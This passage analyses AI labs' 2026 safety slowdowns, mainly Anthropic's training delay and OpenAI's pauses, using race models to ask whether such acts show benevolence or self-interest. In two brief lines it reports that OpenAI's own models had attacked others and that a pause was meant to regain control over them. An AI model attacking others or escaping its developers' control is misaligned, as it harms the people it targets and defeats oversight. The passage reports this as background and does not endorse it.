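At the end of November, two months after OpenAI resumed training, Anthropic announced its own slowdown. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the internal use of another. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei described the training delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its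 progress by January.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic wasn't repairing damage already done. But self-interest could still account for much of it. Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its models from theft, and a stolen model would hurt Anthropic before it hurt anybody else. Smaller research projects continued, and the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay.

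Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. They had first sold for $83 and had fallen below that price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. But if shareholders did welcome the delay, a selfish company could profitably copy it, so it would not work as a costly signal.

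Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit on AI that improves itself and proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore accepting about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wants the law to impose on everyone.

The contest model predicts this gap for any α below 1, because a company loses ground if it waits alone but not if its rivals wait too. The 14-day wait could come from modest benevolence, a selfish wish to look responsible, or a desire to show legislators that a longer wait is practical.

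By early December only a few days had passed, so it was too soon to tell whether any rival would slow down in response. In Gan's model, a single lab that cuts its capability research to almost nothing achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, and six weeks is a much smaller step than that.

### Does a careful company make the race safer?

Amodei co-founded Anthropic believing it could change how the whole industry behaves, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety methods for others to adopt, use responsible practices to attract the best people, and give the public better information about the risks. He claims this could reduce the total risk below what it would be without Anthropic, which is the right comparison.

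Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few have done this, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice, almost without fail. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media. Even a selfish company will copy a safety practice if it is losing engineers for lack of it.

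Outside evidence supports some of this. Obsolete notes that after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, other leading companies released their own. Altman matched Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators the day Amodei made it, and 17 days later the White House Accord included outside auditors. But Anthropic can't take all the credit, because OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood review its systems, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks.

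These examples also show companies copying policies and inspections, rather than investing less because Anthropic did. OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's essay, and the attack by its own models was reason enough to pause.

Amodei says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The opposing case builds on this admission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this "induces others both to race to superintelligence, and to 'the top.'" He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "still woefully inadequate", so he thinks the trade-off is a bad one. He also sees less need to lead, since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place.

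He is also unsure about the recruitment story, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think it values, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests how much good a new competitor must do to offset the harm of its own entry. If a third team joins two selfish teams and no team knows anyone's capability, every team's safety level falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. To cancel that harm, a careful newcomer's example would have to raise every team's safety by half, from 1/3 back to 1/2. That is a demanding standard, although the newcomer might have replaced another entrant instead of adding to the total.

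A safety-minded company can also give itself and others a reason to hurry. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which would be the plainest form of the saviour premium. But he applies much the same reasoning to countries when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Chinese developers believe their rivals must not build it first, both sides have a public-spirited reason to speed up.

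Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, not about anyone's motives. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that they will remain enough. Two people with the same α could therefore disagree, with one favoring a careful company that stays near the frontier and the other favoring no such company.

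### Which acts would deter a selfish company

An act is evidence of benevolence only if a company with an α of 0 would not have done it. The acts of 2026 differ considerably in cost and in how much of it the company could expect to recover.

| Act | What the company gave up | What a selfish company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slower pace | almost nothing | a better reputation, and lower spending if a common rule followed |
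| Signing the White House Accord | the cost of audits and some management time | public confidence and perhaps fewer new laws |
| OpenAI's two pauses | two weeks of some training, then 11 days of its most advanced training | control over models that had attacked others |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | sales of a finished model | less exposure to lawsuits |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | secrecy, and the chance to break promises unnoticed | trust from customers and regulators |
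| Anthropic's delay | at least six weeks on its next model | protection against theft, and a better reputation |

Embedded evaluators would greatly hinder a greedy company, which needs secrecy to build a lead while claiming to show restraint. They would be much less of a problem for a selfish company that prefers mutual restraint to racing and wants to prove it. Admitting evaluators can therefore help distinguish greedy companies from the rest, but it doesn't show that a company cares about the public. How much it helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

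Anthropic's delay is the most likely example of a sacrifice that a selfish company would not make. It counts as one only if Anthropic loses more from the delay than it gains in security and reputation, and outsiders don't have the numbers to judge this.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways that aren't obvious. Anthropic's pause would be easier to interpret if the company extended it well beyond January while losing customers to a rival and seeing its share price fall, because liability and reputation would then explain less and less of the decision.
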